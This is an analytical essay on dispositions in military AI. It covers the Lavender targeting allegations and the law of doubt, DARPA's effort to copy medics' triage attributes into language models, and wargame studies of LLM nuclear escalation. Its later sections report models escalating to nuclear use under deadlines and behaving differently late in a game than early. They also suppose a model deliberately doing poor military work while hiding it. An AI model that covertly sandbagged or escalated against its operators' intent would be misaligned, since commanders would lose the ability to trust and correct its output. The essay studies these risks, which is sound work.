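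In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, which The Guardian published in full in 2024, the military calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It says that analysts must verify each target independently and that it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually. However, in a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, the head of an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre described a tool that rated people by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The officer was talking about a 2021 operation and insisted that humans made the decisions. The lecture is good evidence that such scoring existed, but it doesn't show how officers used it after October 2023.

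The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. One said that the army stopped bombing junior militants on a large scale within about two weeks, but others said that it approved the use of Lavender's lists only around then. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check such claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

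Other investigators have since supported parts of this account. The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* reported that the military used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and turned to an unproven AI system to find more. It also reported that the military often estimated the danger to civilians with a crude model based mainly on phone use across a wider neighbourhood. If so, officers were applying a precise limit on civilian deaths to a very imprecise estimate. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools in use in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

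In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary built on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers. They acknowledge in it that they had already published some of this testimony, so the film is not wholly independent confirmation. The IDF, Israel's military, rejected the film's allegations and objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports a fuller rebuttal, in which the military denied letting AI select targets or approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths. Reporting from more than one newsroom now supports the claim that software was widely used to generate targets, but the 90 per cent figure and the moving threshold still rest on anonymous testimony.

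### Where the law departs from the formula

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status. The formula contains no such rule. If killing a senior commander is valued at ten times the harm of a wrongful strike, the formula permits an attack on anyone with more than a 9 per cent chance of being that commander. The rule on doubt sets a minimum level of certainty for all targets, however valuable, and the formula may raise that minimum but not lower it.

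The Protocol doesn't put a number on that minimum. Nobody in war is ever certain, so the rule must tolerate some doubt. Britain declared when it ratified the Protocol that the rule applies only where there is substantial doubt. An even chance of being wrong is surely substantial doubt, but it is unsettled whether a chance of one in ten or one in twenty is.

Doubt in the legal sense may not be a matter of percentages, because the rule protects each person separately. One officer told +972 Magazine that the army treated mistakes statistically, so an officer unsure about a particular name could still rely on the overall record. But Lavender reportedly flagged some people because they used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. An analyst who spent 20 seconds on a man's name would not learn this about him, though it would be a specific reason to doubt that he was a fighter, however well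 the program had done on several hundred others.

The duty to take precautions applies here too, so attackers should still make a further check if they easily can, even when a score is above the threshold. The version of the formula that allows for a second look supports this, since it requires near certainty when there is little to lose by waiting. An officer who defended the use of Lavender said that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. That may well be true of a list of 37,000 names, but the army decided how long the list would be. It created the shortage of time by generating names faster than its analysts could check them, so it can hardly use that shortage as an excuse.

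The most common objection to a fixed number is that proportionality has to be judged for each attack. Twenty expected deaths might be excessive in an attack on a junior militant asleep at home but not in one on a crew about to fire on a city. The Israeli military doesn't contest this. It says it does not make such assessments "categorically", so the dispute is about what officers did. A number can still properly be used to decide who has to make the judgement. The American general Peter Gersten, whom +972 Magazine quotes, recalled that in the war against Islamic State an attack expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. According to the officers' account of Gaza, a similar number there meant that no one had to make the judgement.

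Combining the two reported settings raises a deeper problem. If killing one junior militant justifies 20 civilian deaths, then it must be worth at least 20 civilian lives. With that value, the formula would permit an attack on a man alone in a field who had a 5 per cent chance of being a militant. The law forbids this, because it treats aiming at a civilian as a different kind of act from harming bystanders in an attack on a lawful target. The formula cannot express that difference, whatever values *B* and *L* take, because it counts both kinds of harm simply as losses.

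Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the laws of war assess attacks one at a time, and so reveal almost nothing about the overall result when software supplies targets by the thousand. By its own count, the Israeli army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the 51 days of the 2014 war. The formula also treats each attack separately. A threshold limits how doubtful each target may be, and a casualty limit restricts the expected deaths in each strike, but neither limits the number of strikes.

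## Copying the dispositions of a trusted person

The numbers for a threshold or a reward can come from a person's decisions. Researchers in DARPA's In the Moment programme measure how a trusted expert makes hard decisions, then set a machine to decide in much the same way. They began with battlefield triage, in which a medic with too little time and too few supplies decides whom to treat first.

DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), explains why the agency wanted a new approach. Developers of self-driving cars fix the value of different risks during training, without involving the people who will ride in the cars. DARPA thought this wouldn't suit armed forces, whose rules of engagement and commanders' intentions change with the situation. Developers also normally test software against right answers, but competent medics often disagree about triage. DARPA proposed to base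 trust on similarity. People might delegate to a machine that shared their "attributes", its word for characteristics such as risk aversion that affect someone's preferences or decisions. The agency wanted machines that could eventually work "human-off-the-loop", with nobody approving or supervising individual decisions.

The call describes two possible uses. A small unit without a doctor might get a machine modelled on a group of experienced medics, whose way of deciding would become the standard for the whole force. The commander of a field hospital might instead get a machine tuned to that commander. The commander would probably have to answer for the machine's decisions, and so has good reason to want it to decide as they would.

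### How the matching works

The researchers start with scenarios that have no agreed right answer. In each, a medic must choose among a few actions, and the choice reveals something about one attribute. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 scenarios for six attributes, including risk aversion. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports trials of four other attributes. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) focuses on two attributes that concern survival.

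| Attribute | What a person with a high score tends to do |
|---|---|
| Risk aversion | Prefer the treatment with the narrower range of outcomes, even if its average outcome is somewhat worse |
| Merit focus | Put patients who are less to blame for the situation first |
| Affiliation focus | Put patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit first |
| Personal safety | Protect themselves first when triage becomes dangerous |
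| Search or stay | Leave current patients to look for more casualties |
| Volume of life | Save as many people as possible, even at the expense of the worst injured |
| Quality of life | Put patients who are likely to function well afterwards first |

The patients bear the risk in nearly all of these. The exception is personal safety, where the medic is in danger, though patients also go untreated if the medic stays under cover.

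One answer reveals little about a person, so Cohn and colleagues combined many into a profile. They first used a single number for each attribute, but even machines built to match a target perfectly then scored only about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1 for alignment. They switched to a distribution, which also records how much a person's choices vary. They estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per scenario, but asked far fewer in their experiments.

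The next step is to steer a language model towards the profile. Hu and colleagues wrote one prompt describing a person high in an attribute and another describing a person low in it. To get a "high" decision, they ran the model five times with each prompt and counted each answer to the high prompt as a vote for the chosen option and each answer to the low prompt as a vote against it. Without steering, Llama 2 13B, the largest model they tested, chose the option that fitted the target about half the time. With steering, it did so 83 per cent of the time for high targets and 86 per cent for low ones.

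Kitware, a software company on the programme, later separated rating the options from choosing between them. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) tests a method in which the model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, from 0 to 1, and simple arithmetic picks the option nearest the target. If a medic's target for search or stay is 0.8, and the options are rated 0.3 and 0.7, the machine picks the second. The target is a level to match, not a weight in a reward formula, so a machine with a target of 0.5 for affiliation will pass over an impartial option if a moderately partial one is available.

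In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a setting reverses a model's decision about whom to treat first. A thief and a person who tried to stop the theft are both hurt, the thief more seriously. The unsteered model chooses the thief. When set to high "moral desert", an attribute much like merit focus, it chooses the other person, and its output includes that person's greater "moral merit" as a reason.

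To measure how well a machine matches a person, Cohn and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P* is the distribution of the person's scores on an attribute, *Q* is the machine's and *M* is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* / *M*)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. But it compares overall patterns, so it can miss differences in particular cases. Suppose a medic leaves to search for casualties in half the scenarios, always when the current patient is stable. A machine that leaves only in the other half, when the patient is bleeding, would have the same distribution and a divergence of 0. DARPA's call requires a machine to show the same attributes in the same contexts, which this comparison alone can't establish.

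Finally, participants see the decisions of several unnamed decision-makers, rate how much they trust each one, and say which they would delegate to. They don't know which decision-makers are machines.

### What the trials found

In an early trial with 32 medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found that alignment did not significantly predict trust for either of their attributes. They attributed this partly to unclear scenarios and too few questions (about 12 per attribute), and revised the method. In the next trial, alignment predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but the results for quality of life were weak until the team rescored the same data in a new way. The new scoring may well be better, but because the team changed it after seeing the results, it needs to be tested on new participants to confirm that it wasn't fitted to chance patterns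 in the data.

McVay and colleagues report a larger test, with 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics. Each participant judged machines that matched their own profile closely, machines that matched it poorly, and a baseline machine. Alignment predicted trust only modestly, with a correlation of 0.22 when the machines matched on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several. It therefore accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. DARPA had aimed for 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second, on a related but different measure of correlation.

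Yet when participants had to choose between the aligned machine and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible, because a person who trusts one machine only slightly more than another will still pick it if forced to choose. The 85 per cent figure doesn't measure how many would let a machine make decisions about their patients if they could make those decisions themselves.

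McVay and colleagues also found that attribute scores predicted behaviour in a less scripted virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which people treated and evacuated casualties. This is encouraging, because a profile drawn from written questions would be of little use if it described only how people answer them. McVay led the programme's evaluation team, and DARPA barred the evaluator from holding a contract to build or measure. But the presentation's co-authors include staff of companies that did both, so an outside replication would be valuable.

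*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes trials that Dstl ran with DARPA's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. The researchers used desk-based and virtual reality exercises to profile how medics weighed merit, affiliation, and the quality and quantity of life. They then showed each medic the decisions of another "medic", which were either aligned or misaligned with that profile, and revealed only afterwards that it was an AI. The paper doesn't report how often participants delegated, and Dstl does not appear to have released any figures since.

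The programme's second phase began in April 2025 and extended it to cyber defence, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. DARPA had originally planned mass-casualty triage for that phase. Network defenders must balance confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping systems running). An agent that finds an intruder on a supply server can cut the server off, which protects the data but may leave troops without ammunition. Cutting the server off and leaving it running could each be called cautious, depending on which loss one fears more.

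The second phase aims for delegation without a human in the loop. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes agents being tested in simulated networks and a goal of raising the preference for aligned machines from 60 to 85 per cent, but reports no results for cyber defence. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues warn in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that trust and governance for such agents remain underdeveloped. By contrast, *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) describes a system, built by a team in a separate DARPA contest, that is intended to support expert responders rather than replace their judgement.

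### Trust and shared faults

A medic who gives up too early on patients with head injuries will probably think a machine that does the same is sensible. The trials could not detect this problem because they measured what participants thought of the decisions, not what would have happened to the patients. Cohn and colleagues warn that a machine matched to someone with a strong quality-of-life score might pass over patients with severe disabilities, and say that personal profiles should not override medical doctrine.

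Experts may disagree about which of four actions is best and still agree that one of them is terrible. This weakens the reply DARPA would give, that nobody can be wrong about these decisions because they have no right answer. Kitware already generates synthetic patients with a physiology simulator, so researchers could at least count how many simulated casualties survive under each profile.

The way DARPA chooses attributes makes the problem worse. In its 2025 *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, DARPA told bidders that no standard set of attributes existed and that "We need to understand what to align to". It wanted attributes that predict trust, but a trait could predict trust because people like to see it in others, whether or not it makes someone a better medic.

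Participants in McVay and colleagues' trial preferred machines that resembled themselves. This supports giving the hospital commander a personal machine, but it may count against the other use in DARPA's call, which is giving an inexperienced unit a machine modelled on experts. A young medic whose profile differs from the experts' may trust such a machine less, even though that medic would benefit from it most.

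A profile also may not record what its owner would endorse. DARPA asked for scenarios that reproduce the stress of real decisions, such as time pressure. The survey in *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) describes a different target, an AI that reasons the way its user would want to "if you had sufficient time and information". A medic might be horrified to learn that they favour their friends when rushed. Copying the medic's rushed decisions would give up one of the few real advantages a machine has here, which is that panic need not affect its decisions.

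*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds that delegating is only one way to handle a decision one can't fully work through. People also follow rules or take small, reversible steps. A forced choice between two machines leaves out these options, though a good rule might serve patients better than either machine.

### The Geneva rule

Two of the attributes conflict with the law. Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949) allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, and prohibits adverse distinctions based on nationality, race, religion and similar criteria. The ICRC likewise allows no distinction among the wounded except on medical grounds. An army medic must therefore treat a badly wounded enemy before a lightly wounded soldier from their own side.

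Affiliation focus measures how far a medic departs from that rule in favour of their own unit, and merit focus measures how far the medic bases the decision on blame. If the thief in *ALIGN*'s example were a captured enemy soldier, treating the other patient first would clearly violate the rule. Dstl's question about affiliation is less clear-cut because it assumes that the injuries are comparable. When medical reasons don't settle who should be treated first, the medic needs another way to choose. That could be a coin toss or the order of arrival, but the Convention gives no support to choosing by affiliation.

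An army can reasonably measure these tendencies, since medics surely have them and knowing how strong they are lets the army train against them. Using the measurement as an engineering target is objectionable, because an affiliation target of 0.7 is a written plan to favour one's own side, while a medic's partiality may be unconscious.

The obvious remedy is to fix affiliation and merit at zero, whatever the commander's own scores, and let only the lawful attributes vary. This may be difficult. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expanded Hu and colleagues' scenarios to 200 and corrected errors in them. GPT-4o, taking a majority vote of its answers, matched high targets 89 per cent of the time but low ones only about half the time. The paper's own method raised the figure for low targets to 68 per cent. Newer models may do better, but an army would have to test the zero settings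 separately, because a good average could hide failures there.

### Where good medics differ

The best defence of the programme is that law and medicine leave some decisions open. Good medics disagree about whether to finish with one casualty or search for others who may be dying out of sight. They also disagree about whether, when supplies run short, to treat the worst injured first or the patients whom a simple treatment would save. No statute settles these questions. *From Talk to Triage* argues on similar grounds for aligning AI to particular users and situations instead of to one universal set of values.

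A profile taken deliberately from a respected surgeon is easier to defend than one that nobody chose, because a machine without a chosen profile still has tendencies. Before any steering, Falcon 7B, one of the models Hu and colleagues tested, chose the "high" option about 61 per cent of the time. Its tendencies came from training that no medic had examined.

Some attributes still make little sense in a copy. A medic who puts personal safety first is protecting a life, but software has no life to protect. If the software controls a rescue robot, copying that caution would delay care for patients in order to protect equipment. If it directs human medics, copying that caution would impose one person's tolerance for danger on others.

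The patient bears most of the risk and has no say in whose profile the system uses. Patients of human doctors have little more choice, since they rarely choose who reaches them first. But a doctor's quirks affect one ward, and the doctor can reconsider on seeing the patient. A profile adopted "across the entire force", as DARPA's call envisages, would repeat the same quirk in thousands of cases. *When Disagreement Matters* (2026) argues that respect for differing values in national-security AI depends partly on whether disagreement reaches a forum with authority. A wounded prisoner has no such forum. Militaries could at least ask soldiers how they would want a machine to rank them before deployment, when none of them knows who will be hurt. McVay and colleagues list support for patient advocates as a possible use of the technology, so the profile needn't always be the medic's.

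### From triage to the use of force

Cohn and colleagues suggest that the same methods could support decisions about rules of engagement. Researchers could put officers and machines through the same scenarios and compare how readily each would fire, so the procedure might work here, but the argument for copying the officer applies much less well.

Targeting differs from triage, where someone must be treated first and delay can kill. An attacker can often hold fire, and the rule on doubt sometimes requires it. Many targeting decisions also involve a question with a right answer, such as whether a truck under the trees is a launcher. Two officers may reasonably differ in their attitude to risk, but if one fires more often because he mistakes trucks for launchers, a machine matched to his choices will reproduce his mistakes as though they were his values. A profile built from choices alone mixes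 his beliefs with his priorities, so researchers would have to measure them separately.

A medic also owes care to everyone on the stretchers, whereas an officer is trying to defeat some of the people in view and must protect others, who can't consent to having their safety depend on the officer's temperament. No trial in the programme has involved a decision to fire. If its main finding did hold for weapons, that would be worrying, because aggressive commanders would prefer aggressive machines and would also be the least likely to stop one from taking a doubtful shot.

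## Dispositions that language models acquire in training

DARPA's researchers picked a medic's profile and then steered a language model towards it. A general-purpose language model used in a military headquarters also has tendencies, but nobody picked them for that job. Its developers trained it mainly to answer questions, write text and produce code for the public. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defence projects that use such models, including Thunderforge, a prototype for drafting operation plans and playing out courses of action.

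A language model in an advisory role can make an attack look better than waiting, even though it fires no weapons itself. The main danger is escalation, which would put the people of the countries in the crisis at risk. Most of them would not know that a language model had any part in the decision.

### Where the tendencies come from

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large body of text. Along with grammar and facts, the model picks up the ways people write about danger and defeat. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested whether models also pick up an attitude to risk. He gave five models a choice of three responses, one safe, one moderately risky and one a gamble, all with the same expected value. Half the descriptions of the situation presented a possible gain and half a possible loss. An agent that followed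 expected value would have no reason to respond differently to the two kinds of description. In a border dispute, the models took the moderate risk of matching the opponent's move in 75 per cent of runs when they faced a loss, but in only 32 per cent when they faced a gain.

People show the same pattern, which prospect theory describes. The pattern disappeared when Payne replaced the stories with bare numbers, so the risk attitude seems to come from the language of the scenario. It also varied between scenarios, mostly failing to appear in a dispute over a trade route and reversing in a scenario about changing jobs. The gamble, which in the military scenarios meant escalating, was chosen once in about 720 decisions in English.

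Developers then adjust the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, rewarding helpfulness and penalising harm, usually with ordinary users in mind. Further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises a wargame by Rivera and colleagues in which each of five models played eight nations for 14 simulated days. All five escalated, and the one that escalated most, GPT-4-Base, was the only one without human-feedback training. This suggests that the training also restrains models in war, though a single model without it is weak evidence.

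A ministry that buys a model can train it further on its own examples or, more cheaply, write instructions for the model to read before each task. WarAgent, an early example from 2023, used "aggressive" and "conservative" instructions for language models that played countries in simulations of historical wars. Such an instruction is a setting like Lockheed's aggressiveness factor, and it has the same weakness, since it is named only for what its author intended. Unlike the factor, it takes effect without retraining, so anyone with access can change it in seconds.

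### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three models in charge of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously.

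The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, down to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 rose from diplomatic protest through conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000, with a first limited nuclear strike at 450, but showed the models only the verbal descriptions.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Share of games in which it reached 450 |
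|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The wins exclude games against copies. The last column slightly overstates actual nuclear use, because two of the actions above 450 are threats.

Claude escalated steadily to threatening cities but never chose all-out nuclear war. It usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but usually went further once nuclear weapons were involved. Gemini was erratic and was the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war.

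Adding a deadline affected GPT-5.2 the most. Without one, it typically peaked at level 175, which meant moving nuclear weapons forward, and its opponents learned that they could pressure it. With a deadline, it typically peaked at 900 and reached 450 in every game. In one 20-turn game, it held back for 18 turns, then chose several nuclear strikes on the nineteenth, describing them as "strictly limited to military targets". A random accident built into the simulation turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. A tester who had watched only the first 18 turns would have concluded that the model was restrained.

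No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. The models de-escalated only by fighting less hard. This is a serious weakness in an adviser, because crises between nuclear powers may end only when someone concedes, as both sides did over Cuba in 1962.

The game's design explains part of this result, because refusing to concede was often good strategy. The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the difference, so a concession nearly always lost territory. The written scenarios also discouraged restraint. In one, allies would defect if the leader backed down, and in another, failure to strike first meant "certain destruction".

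The deadlines also belonged to particular scenarios, some about national survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the danger. But one deadline scenario concerned only mining rights, with everything going to whichever side held more territory on turn 15, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons there too. A deadline that makes defeat certain therefore seems to be enough to lead GPT-5.2 to use them. Payne's explanation is that human-feedback training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation instead of a prohibition. This fits how GPT-5.2 played, though Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

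### The same question five times

Twenty-one games are too few to measure how dependable a disposition is. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses many separate prompts instead of a long game. The researchers were from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also works on Thunderforge. They wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. By changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the threat, they produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses.

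In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

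All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The drone with a 95 per cent threshold would treat the same score the same way every time. A language model's disposition is a range of possible answers, and an officer who asks once sees only one of them. DeepSeek had the second-highest rate of nuclear options, but much of its apparent aggressiveness was inconsistency, since 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones.

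Consistency did not guarantee restraint either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and the most likely to recommend no escalation, yet it also recommended nuclear use most often. Caution in a crisis also did not carry over to other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. The answer options may explain some of those refusals. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of the arms-control questions with a "None of the above" option, 14 of the 24 answers were "None of the above", and all 14 proposed cooperating with conditions.

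The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the wording of the prompt did. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some differences between countries may reflect real doctrine, since states like Pakistan do threaten early nuclear use. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

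### What moves the disposition

A few added words can make a model more aggressive, and may also make it more cautious. Elbaum and Panter tested this on Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, in a version of Rivera and colleagues' wargame. They scored each action from −2 for peace initiatives to 60 for nuclear attack. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the average score by 8 per cent. Telling it to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting lowered the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks.

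They also lowered the temperature, a parameter that controls how random the choice of each word is. Cutting it from 1 to nearly 0 reduced the average by 48 per cent. This may not work on every model. A low temperature makes unlikely choices rarer, which helps if violence is an unlikely choice, but a model whose most likely answer is to attack would attack more often.

Elbaum and Panter's results do not fully support their conclusion that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. They tested one model, with ten simulations for each change. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a country that never responded to an invasion would have scored very well.

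Legal language is a less certain remedy. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland and three other parties in the dispute over Greenland. Escalatory actions, which here included sanctions and hostile statements, made up 10.7 per cent of choices in the basic version. They made up 28.6 per cent when the prompt emphasised possible American coercion, and 10.9 per cent when it instead emphasised fundamental rules of international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. Adl and Williams infer that legal framing can offset the effect of coercion, but they tested the two framings in separate prompts, and the legal prompt produced about the same rate of escalation as the basic version. A prompt that combined the two would be a better test. The sample of 2,572 games also includes 317 that their own checks classed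 as output from a mock program instead of a real model.

An instruction that doesn't mention force can still have a large effect on whether a model recommends it. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise the only nuclear power in the last round of a two-sided contest, when a launch would guarantee victory without retaliation. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the sides were level, it did so in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was losing badly, using Japanese made little difference.

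Touchent then separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning. In the easy-win case, Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when an English prompt told it to reason in English, and in 37 per cent when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral cost and civilian deaths, which the prompt never did. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons preserves more of the memory of their victims, though nobody could check the training data. The instruction to reason in English also had a large effect, more than doubling the original launch rate of 40 per cent even though it did not refer to war.

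Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language, so changing the language seems to reduce launches only in a model that is already less prone to launch. Still, staff at a multinational headquarters could ask the same model the same question in two languages and receive different advice.

### Comparisons with human players

Other simulations look much less alarming. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the briefings and lists of options that American students had used in four crisis exercises, on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. They justified their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation, and seldom in adversarial terms.

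In the second round, the models' agreement with the students fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about what random choice would produce with three to six options on each menu. Every model also chose more severe actions in that round, so cooperative explanations did not guarantee mild actions. Agreement with the students is also a modest standard, because a decision can match theirs and still be unwise.

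These results are compatible with Payne's. The exercises had two rounds at most and did not reward a player for outbidding the opponent. In the basic Greenland game, which also had no military contest to win, the models cooperated in 87 per cent of choices. Extreme escalation appears mainly where the rules reward it or where defeat is close.

### Reluctance that appears as poor work

Human-feedback training may produce restraint that gives way under pressure, as it seems to have done in GPT-5.2. It may also produce restraint that nobody notices, though an open refusal is easy to see. Payne excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro from a study of risk attitudes because it often declined to make the military decisions. Several models also refused when Touchent asked them directly about nuclear use, but answered when the same decision was a move in a board game.

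In the nuclear crises without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost because it was reluctant to escalate. It wrote in its reasoning that its position was getting worse and that opponents were exploiting its restraint, but it kept holding back. Payne suspects that training had taught it to put avoiding escalation above winning. An observer who saw only its moves could have mistaken this restraint for poor strategy.

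None of these studies tested ordinary staff work, but something similar could happen there. Suppose a staff officer asks a model for three ways to strike an air base and receives three poor ones. The officer may conclude that the base is hard to attack, when in fact the model did the job badly because it was trained to avoid harm. If the model estimates civilian casualties just as badly, training meant to protect civilians could lead to their deaths.

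When a cautious machine holds fire, waits or asks a human, the commander knows that something is unresolved. If a model deliberately does poor work and hides it, the commander doesn't know. A model should therefore decline openly when a task would exceed the limits that companies and ministries agree for military use, whatever those limits are. Testers who count only refusals would mistake hidden poor work for full compliance, so they also need to compare the quality of a model's work on matched tasks with and without a military purpose.

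### Initiative and the commander's judgement

Armed forces increasingly want AI to carry out tasks as well as give advice. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) quotes the US Defense Department's January 2026 strategy, which calls for AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. An agent is a program built around a language model that plans its own steps, uses sensors and other tools, and continues until it judges the task complete. For example, a commander might ask an agent which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent would compare camera feeds, intercepted messages and patrol reports, and send a drone for another look if they conflicted.

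Davidovic argues that the abilities that make such an agent useful also take judgement away from the commander. Older systems consulted a human at points their designers had fixed, but this agent decides for itself when the evidence is good enough and when to ask. It also interprets the order, divides it into smaller goals and rearranges them as its memory grows. These are among the most important decisions in the attack, because the handling of intelligence often determines which truck is hit. Davidovic holds that human judgement must at least be a main part of the explanation and justification of what happened. Having a human somewhere in the chain does not meet that standard if neither the commander's intention nor the developer's can explain the strike.

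One reply is that people exercised their judgement earlier, when they built and tested the agent. Davidovic answers that that judgement is too remote from the particular strike. Live supervision would not help much either, because only another AI could keep up with the agent.

A better reply is that commanders have always depended on other people's initiative and interpretation. An intelligence officer decides which source to trust and when to wake the general, and nobody concludes that the general's judgement doesn't matter. An agent might fill the intelligence officer's role if a human still examines the evidence and approves the strike.

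The comparison works only in part. A general can question the officer, knows from experience whether that officer tends to exaggerate, and can punish negligence. An agent whose recommendation may change when someone repeats the question gives the general much less to rely on. This is an objection to undependable agents, not to initiative as such. Human judgement could again explain the strike if the agent had to present the original images behind each identification and a person had time to study them. The 20 seconds that one officer reported for Lavender would not be enough. Davidovic's conclusion is therefore most convincing for agents that armed forces adopt to save the time this study takes. In those agents, the readiness to stop and ask is the most important part of the disposition, and the model's training would largely determine it.

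### From games to use

GPT-5.2 took part in several of these studies, and they disagree sharply about it.

| Test | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Long crisis in which escalation gains territory | Reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same rules, with defeat final on a known turn | Reached it in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | One-off advice to a real state, with no score | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
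| Touchent | Last round, launch wins and nobody can retaliate | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

No single rate in the table is the model's true level of aggressiveness. The tests set it different tasks, and a model in a headquarters would face yet another, with real intelligence reports, other software and its own instructions. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a deployed model would recommend an attack. The models' sensitivity to the situation, the role and the wording probably carries over better, because different teams found it using different models and rules, and there is no obvious reason why it would disappear in real work.

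Whoever sets a model's disposition should therefore test the whole configuration, including the model version, instructions, temperature and language, and repeat each prompt many times. The tests should include scenarios in which the model is losing and has little time left, and the model's options should include conceding and asking for more information. A later change to any part of the configuration may change the disposition, and so may require a new weapons review.

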